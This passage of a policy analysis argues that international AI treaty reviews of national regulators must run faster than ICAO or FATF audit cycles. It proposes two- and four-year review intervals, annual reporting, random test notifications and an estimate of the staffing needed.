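The existing systems are too slow for AI. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025, and states or ICAO postponed seven more. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once, even without follow-up visits. It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. ICAO is considering time limits for old results. Its earlier *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* described unstable funding and heavy reliance on borrowed staff and consultants.

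The FATF planned a six-year cycle for its current round of reviews. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which would amount to a factor of about 700 over six years. A law that was adequate at one review could be nearly useless by the next.

Repeating the whole review every few months would be wasteful, though, because courts, budgets and inspection powers change more slowly than models. States that host frontier developers or very large data centres could have a full review every two years, and other parties every four. Every party would report its current thresholds, staff numbers and enforcement figures each year. Test notifications could arrive at random times, about twice a year. A serious incident that exposed a weak regulator, or a change to the treaty's threshold, should trigger a short review of the affected rules within 60 days.

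A small staff could carry out the full reviews. If ten states hosted the industry, the treaty body would review five a year. Six people working eight weeks on each review would take 240 person-weeks a year, or between five and six full-time staff if each works 44 weeks. Finding people who understand both regulation and frontier models might be harder than paying them. A state's passing mark should expire on schedule even if the state postpones its next review, since a government with a failing regulator would otherwise have an incentive to delay.
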